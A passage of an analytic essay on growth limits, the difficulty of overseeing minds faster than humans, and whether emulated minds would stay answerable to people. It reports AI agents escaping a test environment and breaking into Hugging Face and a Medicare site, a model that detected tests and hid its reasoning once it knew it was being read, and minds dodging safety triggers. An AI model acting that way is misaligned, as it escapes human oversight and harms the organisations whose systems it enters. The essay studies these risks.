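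Forty doublings of software alone would leave plenty of room for acceleration. In the earlier example, where the first doubling takes a year and the returns to research are 1.2, all forty take about 14 years instead of the 40 they would take at a constant pace. But the returns would have to stay above 1 throughout, and they might fall below that long before software reached its ceiling.

Emulations probably have less room for software improvement, because they must keep behaving like the people they copy. Simulating them at the level of individual neurons rather than at the electrical level would save a factor of 10,000, or 13 doublings. Adding 22 doublings from chips and 44 from energy gives 79 doublings in the number of emulations, which would take six and a half years at one doubling a month.

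### Running out of atoms

Growth could continue for a while beyond the limit set by the Sun's output if people or machines spread to other stars. But they could not travel faster than light, so the percentage growth of the region they reached would slow over time. After t years, that region would be a sphere with a radius of at most t light-years, and a sphere expanding at that speed grows in volume at a rate of 3/t a year. That is 3 per cent a year after a century, 0.3 per cent after a thousand years and 0.03 per cent after ten thousand. The resources within reach therefore could not support any constant rate of growth forever, however low.

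Holden Karnofsky, who writes Cold Takes, and Robin Hanson have both calculated how long ordinary economic growth could last. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky starts with growth of 2 per cent a year, which doubles the economy every 35 years. After 8,200 years, the economy would be 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. The galaxy has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's world economy. By the same standard, he estimates that an economy could double every year for at most about 250 years, or every month for at most about 20 years.

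An economy could not keep doubling every month for 20 years, because nothing could get further than 20 light-years from Earth in that time. In under 16 years, it would grow by a factor of about 10⁵⁷, which is roughly the number of atoms in the solar system. Using the matter in nearby stars would add only a few months.

In Overcoming Bias' *Limits To Growth*, Hanson assumes faster growth, with the economy doubling every 15 years, which would multiply it by 10²⁰⁰ in 10,000 years. Business Insider's *Futurist economist predicts permanent slowdown within one million years* quotes a similar argument from *The Age of Em*, where Hanson writes that growth must end "soon" on a scale of billions of years.

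### Can value grow without energy?

The things people value need not use much energy or matter. Replying to Hanson, Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib (2009) that growth could continue in simulations, since "Economics is about value, not matter". If people enjoy virtual goods as much as real ones, they could keep getting richer despite a shortage of atoms.

The world economy has moved slightly in this direction, with energy use per dollar of output falling by about 1.1 per cent a year, according to Murphy. But many everyday uses of energy are already close to their efficiency limits. Electric motors are 80 to 90 per cent efficient, and the best lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical maximum. At 1.1 per cent a year, a threefold improvement would take about a century. Computing can improve much more before it reaches Landauer's limit.

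After that, growth would have to come from activities that use almost no additional resources. Murphy imagines an economy that keeps growing tenfold a century after its supply of physical resources stops growing. If half of the economy depended on those resources at the start, that half would shrink to 5 per cent after 100 years and 0.5 per cent after 200. He thinks this makes little sense, because food and energy would be nearly free even though everyone needs them and nobody can produce more. One person could buy up the whole supply and raise the price.

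This amounts to a claim about σ, the elasticity of substitution between physical goods and everything else. If σ is 0.5, an economy that starts out half physical can at most double, however much the non-physical half grows. At 0.8 it can grow 16-fold, and at 1 or above there is no limit. Murphy is probably right that σ is below 1 for human beings, because software can't replace food, but nobody has measured it for an economy like this. Emulations would need electricity instead of food, and the only substitute for electricity is more efficient computing, which also has limits.

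Hanson doubts that anyone could value a virtual life enough to sustain 10²⁰⁰-fold growth. That is at least 10¹³⁰-fold growth for each atom in the galaxy, and he considers a standard of living 10¹⁴⁰ times subsistence. A fairly risk-averse person at subsistence level should then prefer a 1 in 10⁶⁹ chance of that life to a guaranteed rise to today's average income. Hanson thinks no experience could be worth that to a human. Caplan replied on Econlib by imagining a universe containing one person and a virtual reality machine in which that person is a god, and asked why this person's standard of living isn't infinitely higher than ours. Hanson asked in return whether the person would really give up half an ordinary income for an arbitrarily small chance of playing god.

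Karnofsky's *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"* uses the idea of a "perfect year", in which every second is worth as much as the world now produces in a year. If every atom in the galaxy were a person having such a year, 2 per cent annual growth would still reach that total value in about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky's own figure is 9,150, because he counts ten times too many seconds in a year.) He concedes that this is not a proof, since someone might discover even better experiences.

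Hanson's argument is the strongest, but it depends on human preferences. He accepts that someone could perhaps design creatures that valued virtual pleasures far more than humans do. Emulations would start with human preferences, so the argument would apply to them until someone changed those preferences.

Even if Caplan is right, the remaining growth would be easier to live with, because the number of minds and machines would have stopped doubling, along with their demand for land and power. But new inventions could still cause harm, since a dangerous design need not take much energy to build.

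## Can people oversee minds that think faster than they do?

The laws of physics allow a great deal of growth, so people who wanted to avoid its dangers would have to oversee it as it happens. Oversight means repeatedly noticing what is happening, understanding it, deciding what to do, and acting. If these steps take longer than the harm does, the overseers can only deal with the damage afterwards.

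Overseers need time to notice a problem as well as time to decide what to do, so deciding quickly helps little if noticing takes weeks. They can shorten these steps, slow the harm, or make it easier to undo. A bank that holds large transfers for a day may notice fraud no sooner, but it has an extra day to stop the payment.

### What a day is worth to a faster mind

An emulation sped up 1,000 times does about 2.7 years of thinking in a day. The table shows how long some ordinary human delays would feel to minds at three speeds.

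| Human time | Speed-up of 10 | Speed-up of 1,000 | Speed-up of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 10 minutes | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| 1 hour | 10 hours | 6 weeks | 114 years |
| 1 day | 10 days | 2.7 years | 2,700 years |
| 30 days | 10 months | 82 years | 82,000 years |

Vinge's argument about the prisoner and its slow keepers also applies to legal notice periods. Suppose a law required 30 days' notice before anyone took a risky step. While officials considered the plan for a month, an emulation running 1,000 times faster than a human would have 82 years of its own time to prepare for their answer.

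The figures count only thinking time, and causing harm usually takes more than thinking. An emulation that wanted to build something dangerous would still have to wait for deliveries, so people could watch for orders of equipment and materials. The figures apply most directly to work done entirely on computers, such as hacking, trading and software research.

Overseeing faster minds also poses a different problem from overseeing more of them. Adding reviewers helps when there is more work to check, but it doesn't do much to speed up judging a plan that takes one person an hour to assess. During that hour, an emulation running 1,000 times faster than a human has the equivalent of about six weeks to act.

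People could make the emulation wait for their approval, but this would slow its work. Suppose it needs approval after each week of its own time, which is about ten minutes of calendar time, and each approval takes an hour. It then works for ten minutes in every seventy, and its average speed-up falls from 1,000 to about 144. An owner with competitors would therefore want fewer approvals.

### Code review at one company

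Programmers already have to check work that arrives faster than they can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 proposed code changes between January 2024 and April 2026. At such companies a colleague normally reads each proposed change before it becomes part of the program. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of changes each engineer completed, with the help of AI. The company reached the target after ten months, by which time it labelled about 90 per cent of changes as AI-authored.

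| Measure | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Number of proposed changes | 1 | 3.1 |
| Number of people reviewing | 1 | 1.5 |
| Changes per reviewer | 1 | 2 |
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

People reviewed more changes than before, but the number of changes grew faster. For every 100 changes in the early period, there were 310 by the end, and the number that went through without human review rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99. Reviewers also commented on a smaller share of the changes they reviewed. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

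He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers later reversed about the same share of changes as before, and AI-authored changes were no more likely to lead to bug fixes than to new features over the next two weeks. The AI reviewers may have been good enough, or the faults may take longer to appear. He and colleagues also warn that their measures miss security incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The study covered one company, with unlimited budgets for AI tools. Still, its engineers were only about twice as productive as before, and that was enough to leave a third of the changes without a human reader.

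Something similar seems to be happening in open-source AI research software. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted changes per quarter. Among contributors it classes as "fleet operators", the share of changes formally reviewed by another person fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per line of code, even on changes with no sign of AI. AI-written changes were typically reviewed less often than others, but this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so the cause may be the habits of the people who use AI most.

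Companies hope that AI reviewers will take over the extra reviewing work. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed more than 1,000 people and tested whether those who used AI for reviewing had less trouble with the volume of work. The results didn't support the idea that AI review removes the problem, but they are only correlations, and the interviews suggest that overloaded reviewers are the ones who turn to AI.

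The work of checking AI agents could grow quickly. According to 80,000 Hours (2026), a nonprofit that gives career advice, OpenAI says its agents do about three days of work for each day its human researchers do. If a researcher could check a day of an agent's work in two hours, checking three days' worth would take six hours of an eight-hour day, and checking four days' worth would take the whole day.

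### How long people took to notice in 2026

Two incidents in 2026 show how long each step of the loop can take. In the first, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. According to *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters report by Satter, Seetharaman and Cai, the break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped it, then announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI learned of its agents' role only after that announcement. The two companies first spoke around 20 July. OpenAI (2026) announced the incident on 21 July and said its security team had found the unusual activity internally. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the Reuters report contained "several inaccuracies" but didn't identify them.

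OpenAI had earlier warnings. Metz and Stone reported in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an internal team saw in late May that models under test were reaching the internet. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the on-call staff investigated and decided that the test didn't need to stop. So people noticed the warnings but failed either to understand them or to make the right decision. OpenAI has since accepted that it could have responded earlier to some of these signals. That is easier to see in hindsight, because a team that stopped work at every odd alert might get little done.

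The other incident took much longer to come to light. In June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending accessed files without authorisation on a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The dates below come mostly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

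| Step | Date in Australia | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gains access | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | by 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
| The agency's staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| They confirm the flaw | 15 September | 88 |
| The Prime Minister's office learns of it | about 19 September | 92 |
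| The government tells the public | 24 September | 97 |

OpenAI found the incident only when it reviewed billions of test and training runs. The government's systems never detected it, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* (2026), OpenAI emailed the agency at a public inbox that staff checked once a day and that often received hoaxes. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

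To a mind that thinks 1,000 times faster than we do, the 97 days would be 266 years, and the day and a half the email went unseen would be four years. Nobody seems to have treated the case as an emergency, so a more alarming incident might have been handled faster. But Services Australia had trouble with deadlines before AI agents were involved. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports that a 2023 internal audit found the agency wasn't finishing its data breach assessments within the 30 days the law allows.

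These delays also come only from incidents that somebody eventually discovered. Any that nobody has discovered have longer delays still.

### Rules that work at machine speed

Slow overseers can decide in advance what a machine should do in an emergency. Stock exchanges have done this for decades, and it made a difference on 6 May 2010. American share prices, already down about 4 per cent that day, fell a further 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and rebounded almost as quickly. Staff of the two American market regulators reconstructed the events in a joint report that September.

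At 2:32 p.m., a large fund started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace by trading volume, regardless of price. Fast trading programs bought some of the contracts and began trading them back and forth among themselves. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In one 14-second period, these fast programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

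At 2:45 and 28 seconds, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and then began to recover. No person could have worked out what was happening and ordered a pause that quickly, but the exchange had expected trouble at that speed and had programmed the response beforehand. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom draws the lesson that such safeguards need to be programmed in advance.

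People also helped afterwards, when the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. They could do this because a trade is a record that both sides can reverse, but they couldn't have undone the theft of a secret or the release of a virus.

Rules like these work only for the kinds of trouble their authors expected. Market-wide trading pauses had existed in America since the 1987 crash, but they didn't trigger in 2010 because prices didn't fall far enough. A rule can also backfire. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes if shares fell 5 per cent and closed the market early if they fell 7 per cent. Investors apparently hurried to sell before the market closed, and the authorities abandoned the rule after four trading days.

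Unlike a market crash, an emulation might deliberately avoid the trigger. If officials reviewed a rule once a year, an emulation that thought 1,000 times as fast as a person would have a thousand years of thinking time to find a harmful course of action that the rule didn't cover.

### Chains of fast overseers

The main proposal for overseeing fast minds is to use other fast minds, with people at the end of the chain, but these overseers are only useful if people have prepared them beforehand. Hugging Face used this approach on a small scale. AI software sorting through its security data flagged a break-in, and AI agents then analysed a log of more than 17,000 actions. A person spending one minute on each would need 35 working days. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents took hours to do work that would usually take days. However, the commercial models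 the company tried first refused the job because their safety filters couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, so it switched to a model it could run on its own computers.

A chain of overseers could cover a large difference in speed. If an overseer can supervise a mind ten times faster than itself, people could supervise emulations running at 10 times human speed, which would supervise others at 100 times, which would supervise workers at 1,000 times. If running costs are proportional to speed, as Hanson expects, one overseer at each level would add only 11 per cent to the cost of a worker.

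Errors build up along such a chain. If each link passes on 95 per cent of the serious problems that reach it, people hear about 86 per cent of them after three links and 74 per cent after the six needed for a speed-up of a million. At 90 per cent per link, the figures are 73 and 53 per cent. The overseers could instead stop problems themselves without reporting them first. That would be faster and avoid most of the loss, but people would learn of decisions only afterwards, and much would depend on the judgement of the overseer closest to the work.

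Even a chain of perfectly honest overseers has to leave things out. At a speed-up of 1,000, a worker that writes 2,000 words in each day of its own time would produce 2 million words per calendar day. A person who reads 250 words a minute can read 120,000 in eight hours. The overseers in between would have to drop at least 94 per cent of the material, so they would decide what people saw.

Adding more overseers at each level would help if they made different mistakes. Three independent overseers that each miss 10 per cent of problems would all miss the same one only 0.1 per cent of the time. But if half of each overseer's misses came from a blind spot they all shared, together they would still miss at least 5 per cent of problems, however many overseers there were. Copies of one mind are likely to share blind spots, and an overseer copied from the same mind as the worker might share its aims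 too. Emulations of different people, or AI models from different developers, would be safer, though models trained on much the same text may still share faults.

Emulated overseers would also age quickly. At a speed-up of 1,000, they would experience a lifetime in a calendar month. People could restart the same saved copy every morning, so that no overseer experienced more than 2.7 years of work, but each new copy would know about earlier work only from its predecessors' notes.

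People could also check a random sample of the overseers' decisions. Checking 1 per cent of them would give a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one of a hundred bad decisions. If there were only one bad decision, even a disastrous one, the chance would be 1 per cent. Sampling therefore works much better against carelessness than against a single well-planned act.

All of these checks assume that people can tell a good decision from a bad one, which may become harder. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI's Astra model could tell around half the time that it was being tested. Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence if the model knows about the test. Astra also wrote down much less of its reasoning when it learned that someone was reading it.

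People may also lose the skill of finding faults, since programmers who approve changes without comment get little practice at it. *Comprehension Audits* proposes auditing how well people understand automated research. One way to test reviewers would be to plant known faults and count how many they find. Airports already test screeners this way, using software that adds images of weapons to the X-rays of passengers' bags.

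Checking work can be much easier than doing it. A simple program can confirm that every step of a long mathematical proof is valid, even if nobody could have found or can follow the proof. People then only need to trust the program and read the statement that was proved. This should work for mathematics and some software, where people can state exactly what they want. Nobody has stated exactly what makes a law good or a new technology safe, so people would still have to judge those themselves.

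### A century in a decade

Governments also have to make decisions about AI, and they do so more slowly than companies. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to speed up research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. They expect this to force people to make important decisions in quick succession, many of them hard to reverse, about issues such as new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracies and the moral status of digital minds.

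If a century of progress took ten years, technology would move at ten times its usual pace. The table shows how long some past laws and treaties took, and how much progress would happen in that time at the faster pace.

| Law or treaty | Time taken | Progress in that time at ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, from the report of the ozone hole (1985) to signing (1987) | 2 years 4 months | 23 years |
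| EU AI Act, from proposal (2021) to entry into force (2024) | 3 years 3 months | 33 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, from the first working group (1980) to entry into force (1997) | 17 years | 170 years |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, from the first atomic test (1945) to entry into force (1970) | 25 years | 250 years |

Governments can act much faster when they agree there is an emergency. The British parliament passed its main coronavirus law in six days in March 2020. The Montreal Protocol was quick partly because few companies made the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. International agreements on weapons are harder, since each country wants proof that the others are complying.

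Fast AI advisers could speed up some steps of legislation by drafting laws and predicting objections. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people can't always leave such problems to future AI, because some will arise before AI is capable enough to help and some opportunities to act will close early. Legislators and voters also need time to be persuaded, and it's unclear whether anyone should hurry them much.

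Some harms take years to become visible, however good the advisers are. Diseases caused by asbestos usually appear decades after people breathe in the fibres. If a material invented in a compressed decade had a similar effect, its victims would fall ill long after that decade ended, when many later products might depend on it. Faster research might find quicker ways to test for such harms, but it couldn't shorten the time they take to develop in people.

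The objections to Hanson's monthly doubling also apply here. If experiments and factories hold technology back, the century of progress may take several decades, and even METR's estimate for Anthropic is only a doubling of the pace in one field. But even a doubling would be difficult for legislators. The EU had trouble keeping up at the ordinary pace, when ChatGPT appeared during negotiations over the AI Act and negotiators had to add rules for models of that kind.

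Lawmakers can prepare by agreeing in advance on how to change a rule. The Montreal Protocol lets its members tighten limits on chemicals it already covers without ratifying a new treaty, and the stricter limits normally bind every member six months after formal notice. Members have used this procedure several times. If technology advanced at ten times its usual pace, five years of progress would happen in those six months.

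## Would a society of emulated or linked minds stay answerable to humans?

Supervising one fast mind means checking its work, but humans living alongside a whole society of them would also need some control over its laws, wealth and weapons. The society would be answerable to humans if they could find out what it was doing, object, and make it change course. People usually do this by voting, but emulations that could be copied would quickly outvote humans. If a million emulations doubled in number every month, they would outnumber eight billion humans after 13 months. Hanson agrees that one vote per emulation would work badly, and thinks that weighting votes by speed is more feasible. A typical emulation, running at 1,000 times human speed, might then have a thousand votes for each human's one.

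### Owners instead of voters

Hanson hopes that owning property will protect humans when voting can't. At first humans would own most of the emulation economy, so they could live on the returns after losing their wages. He expects their share of the world's wealth to fall even as their total wealth grows fast. He compares them to today's retirees, whom workers rarely kill or rob. In *The Age of Em*, as quoted by Caplan on Econlib, Hanson writes that emulations "may be reluctant to expropriate or exterminate ordinary humans", provided that they share or closely connect their legal, financial and political systems with those of humans and keep many social ties to them.

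The argument depends mostly on the legal condition. In *Prefer Law to Values*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson asks readers to imagine choosing a foreign country to retire in. He says most would look for cheap goods, people they liked, and a government that kept theft in check, and few would study surveys of the inhabitants' values. Hanson thinks humans should choose their robots in the same way. If robots use the same law to keep the peace among themselves as with humans, robbing humans would weaken a system that the robots all need.

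Suppose that humans start out owning everything, that the economy doubles every month, and that human wealth doubles only every two months because people spend part of their returns. After a year humans are 64 times as rich, but they own a sixty-fourth of an economy that has grown 4,096-fold. Seizing the human share would add as much to the emulations' wealth as 17 hours of ordinary growth. Even if those hours feel like nearly two years to them, the gain is too small to justify damaging the rules they trade under.

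Emulations might also have a selfish reason to protect slow minds. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson says an emulation would have a useful career of perhaps a century of its own time and then have to retire to a slower speed. Emulations that expect to become slow and unproductive have reason to oppose robbing those that already are.

However, a law can protect most owners from one another and still leave one group exposed. In 1832 the United States Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, yet in 1838 the army drove most of the remaining Cherokee off their land. Property rights among white Americans survived. Emulations could likewise rob humans and keep honouring contracts with each other, as long as the robbery didn't make them fear they would be next.

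Land would be an obvious target. Hanson expects emulations to leave the land outside their few cities to humans, at least for a while. But if their energy use kept doubling every month, they would soon want that land for solar panels. Humans who owned land could get very rich by leasing it, provided their titles still held. Many people own no land, and the poorer half of humanity has only about 2 per cent of the world's wealth. Hanson advises everyone to get assets or insurance beforehand, because the change could take as little as five years once it began.

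The argument also assumes that emulations own property. Emulations enslaved by companies would have no property to protect, and they would have strong reason to overturn the legal order that human owners depend on. Hanson thinks slavery is possible but barely profitable, because free emulations would already work for little more than the cost of their hardware. Caplan disagrees, pointing to Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked quickly under threat of death. He argues that threats work well on people who can't quit.

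Caplan's main objection is that many generations of emulations would pass in one human year. If each generation had only a 0.5 per cent chance of expropriating humanity, he calculates, the chance over that year would be around 40 per cent. His figure implies about 100 generations a year. If emulations ran 1,000 times faster than humans and a generation lasted 25 of their years, there would be 40 generations a year and the chance would be 18 per cent. Both figures assume that each generation decides afresh whether to expropriate humanity. If the first few generations built stable institutions, the risk from later ones could be far lower.

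Hanson replied that he had offered "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee. He expects the era of emulations to last only a year or two of human time and says he doesn't know what would follow. So even if he is right about that era, he gives no reason to think humans would be safe for the rest of their lives.

### What competition would select

People could lose out through competition as well as robbery. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, asks which kinds of mind would multiply if nobody controlled the process. He imagines emulated people who stop doing their own arithmetic because a specialist program does it better, then buy in their language skills, and finally let a hired module run their personal affairs. Those who insisted on doing all their own thinking would lose ground to more efficient rivals. The result might be a rich and clever society of linked parts with nobody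 conscious in it. Bostrom allows that the parts might have to fit each other so closely that whole, human-like minds remained the most efficient, but he sees no strong reason to count on it.

In Bostrom's milder scenario, minds stay conscious but do only dull work. People value humour, love, art and play partly because these traits helped their ancestors, but they might not help anyone in an economy of copies. Some may have evolved as ways to show off health or wit. Bostrom doubts that their value as signals would preserve them, because an auditor could inspect an emulated mind directly and certify its abilities.

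People can afford such pleasures now because the economy has grown faster than the population. Human children take years to grow up, and most parents want only a few. Neither limit applies to software. The table shows what could happen if half the minds in a population only worked and doubled in number every month, while the other half spent a tenth of their resources on enjoying life and so grew 10 per cent more slowly.

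| Time | Growth in minds that only work | Growth in minds that enjoy life | Share that enjoy life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 year | 4,096-fold | 1,800-fold | 30% |
| 3 years | 69 billion-fold | 5.7 billion-fold | 8% |
| 5 years | 10¹⁸-fold | 2 × 10¹⁶-fold | 1.5% |

In this example, no one steals from anyone, and the number of minds that enjoy life grows enormously. Bostrom still counts it as a disaster, because the other minds use up matter and energy that could have supported better lives. Someone who cares about the number of good lives rather than their share of the total might disagree. But once growth reached physical limits, the minority who enjoy life would depend on a much stronger majority to respect their property, and Bostrom doubts that the majority would keep doing so.

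He considers two remedies. The first is to prevent purely competitive minds from arising. Careful copying could eliminate random errors, but minds also change as they learn, new combinations of modules could produce characters that nobody planned, and some people alive today would gladly give up leisure to have more copies. The second is to change the incentives by taxing the outsourcing of mental functions and subsidising minds that keep their full range of abilities.

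In the example, a tax that slowed the work-only minds by a tenth would hold the shares steady. A country that imposed the tax would double in size only 10.8 times in a year, while an untaxed rival would double 12 times. After three years the rival would be 12 times as large. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, meaning a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could sustain such a policy.

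Bostrom's conclusion is less drastic than it sounds because he defines "singleton" broadly. A singleton could be a world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance of leading powers or even a shared moral code with some means of enforcing itself. He is concluding that the main powers would have to coordinate effectively, which is hard to dispute if rivals grow at such speeds. He adds that he hasn't shown competition would turn out this way, and that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

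A singleton might also protect everything Bostrom wants to protect without answering to any human. He sees no fundamental moral difference between minds that run on neurons and minds that run on silicon, so a world of flourishing emulations would avoid the disaster he describes even if it ignored human wishes.

### Copies with a common purpose

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman argues that self-sacrificing groups of copies, which he calls superorganisms, would have an advantage because their members would be willing to be deleted. An emulation could save itself at its most alert, run a copy of that version for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. He thinks this might multiply output severalfold. Trainers could also teach thousands of copies in different ways, keep the best and delete the rest. Most people would refuse such terms, but someone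 who regarded every copy as another self, or who was devoted enough to a cause, might accept them. If wages were barely above the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage would let these groups outbid everyone else for computers.

The same willingness makes it possible to mass-produce loyal officials. A government could test copies of one emulation in staged situations to learn what they would do, then staff its army, police and civil service with billions more from the same saved file. Replacing each copy after a short period of work would stop its opinions from drifting. Shulman points out that there could be one such official for every resident, and that they could enforce a liberal constitution as easily as a permanent tyranny.

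This would remove an old obstacle to coups: ordinary soldiers may not go along with them. In August 1991, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the attempted coup collapsed within days. An army copied from one carefully tested soldier would either all refuse or all obey, and the outcome would depend on who chose the soldier and wrote the tests. The copies would also share the same weaknesses, so an enemy who stole one could rehearse threats and arguments on it until one worked.

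Superorganisms might also take more risks in war. Shulman imagines a country that could destroy its rival by striking first but would lose 90 per cent of its own inhabitants in the retaliation. Humans would find that loss unbearable, but a superorganism that could double its numbers every month would recover in less than three and a half months, and its members would see the losses as routine deletions.

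On the other hand, such groups could make agreements that human governments can't. In 1963 the nuclear powers left underground explosions out of their test ban, partly because they could not agree on inspections, which the Soviet Union regarded as a cover for spying. Shulman proposes inspection teams made up of copies from every member state. They could look at everything, send only short public messages, and then return to a saved state from before the inspection. Each state would learn only whether the others were cheating. Extending this to more states could produce a singleton. Human governments could use the method too, but they would have to trust both the computers running the inspectors and the inspectors' reports.

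*Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson's reply, argues that shared values usually hold small groups such as firms and teams together much better than large ones such as nations. A group that kept restarting one saved mind would also innovate less, unless someone could merge what its copies learned. Hanson thinks property, contracts and trade would bring most of the same gains more cheaply. For example, an emulation could agree before being copied that the copy's life would end when the copy could no longer pay for its hardware.

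This is a good argument against a single superorganism taking over the world by outcompeting everyone, but a weaker one against coups, since plotters need their army to stay loyal for only a few days. Hanson also expects most wages to go to about a thousand "clans", each consisting of all the copies of one person, and thinks that shifting coalitions of clans may dominate politics. He expects strong central rulers to be more feasible than today, because a leader could run faster than everyone else and fill sensitive posts with temporary copies. He therefore forecasts more concentrated power than his economics might suggest.

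### Institutions that no longer need people

Hanson relies on courts and governments to keep protecting humans who no longer work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) question this assumption in *Gradual Disempowerment*. People influence the economy, the state and culture openly, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but also because these systems need them to function. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumers account for roughly 70 per cent of spending. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and have often extended schooling and political rights to people whose cooperation they needed. Ideologies have also needed people to spread them, so even harmful ones have had to leave enough people alive to do so.

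Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove this dependence without any plot or sudden leap in ability. Firms that keep humans in charge lose business to firms that don't. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, and those companies can use their wealth to influence both laws and public opinion. People might notice this and still fail to stop it, because the institutions they would use to resist would be changing too.

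States that live on oil money offer a partial test. Some Gulf monarchies tax their citizens lightly, support them generously and give them little say in government. Norway also grew rich on oil, but it remained a democracy. It already had strong democratic institutions when companies found the oil in 1969, which suggests that having them beforehand matters a great deal. But Norway still needs its citizens as workers and soldiers, so its example can't show whether those institutions would survive if it didn't.

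If emulations were cheap, workers could lose their bargaining power suddenly, within months or a few years. Voters and courts would have less time to adapt, though a sudden loss is also easier to notice and organise against. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they combine steadily advancing AI with a steady loss of human influence. The two need not go together, because people who lost their incomes might well disrupt AI's progress before they lost their votes.

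Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but control a shrinking part of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer afford land, energy or food. Relative disempowerment is close to the comfortable retirement that Hanson hopes for. Kulveit and colleagues regard it as an enormous loss of human potential, while Hanson describes humans watching the new world "in wonder". Caplan thinks the humans in Hanson's scenario would be fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge, and asks whether anyone pities General Motors' main shareholders because they don't assemble cars themselves.

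The comparison with shareholders works only if the owners can still dismiss the managers. Shareholders rely on auditors, regulators and courts whose staff think at the same speed as they do. If emulations staffed all of these, humans might hold the shares but have no way to enforce their rights. Ownership would then determine how comfortably people lived, for as long as the emulations chose to honour it, but it wouldn't give people control.

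### Emulations as supervisors

Emulations might instead help humans control other kinds of AI. They could think fast enough to follow what an AI was doing, and their motives would at first be familiar human ones. IEET's *Whole Brain Emulation as a Building Block for AGI* reports Shulman and Anna Salamon's argument that humanity's odds would improve if emulation came before general AI. Emulated researchers could, for example, do many years of safety work in a few calendar months. But Salamon warns in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI* that emulation is "not a stable resting point", so it would at best help people through a later transition to AI.

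In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, Eth (2017) compares emulation with AI designed from scratch and with AI loosely based on the brain. He starts from Bostrom's view that brain-inspired AI is the least safe of the three, because it would be messier than a designed system, and so harder to give chosen goals, and would lack the safeguards of a faithful copy, such as compassion. Eth concludes that developing emulation first would be safer than developing designed AI first. He favours work on nanoscale probes that record activity inside the brain, because emulation needs such fine detail more than brain-inspired AI does.

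The main difficulty with this plan, which Bostrom raises in *Superintelligence*, is that research towards emulation may produce brain-inspired AI first. Even if emulation arrived first, the world would go through two dangerous transitions, to emulation and then to AI, instead of one.

Suppose, for illustration, that going straight to designed AI carries a 30 per cent risk of disaster, and that the arrival of emulations carries a 10 per cent risk. Developing emulations first is then safer only if it cuts the later risk from AI below about 22 per cent. If it cuts that risk to 11 per cent, the two transitions together carry a risk of about 20 per cent. But emulation research could lead to brain-inspired AI instead. If that carries a 40 per cent risk, pushing the research is worthwhile only if it ends in emulation more than half the time.

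Supervisors made of software also have weaknesses that human supervisors don't. Whoever controls the computer could threaten a copy, slow it down, or change its software to imitate the effects of drugs or brain surgery. Bostrom suggests guarding against unwanted changes by giving an unaltered copy the power to reverse them. That wouldn't help if an intruder controlled both copies.

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that the effect of publishing emulation research openly depends largely on computer security. If people can keep the computers that run emulations secure, openness seems to make the research safer. If every computer is ultimately easy to break into, openness may make it more dangerous. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 are a bad sign for security, although AI may also help defenders find and fix weaknesses.

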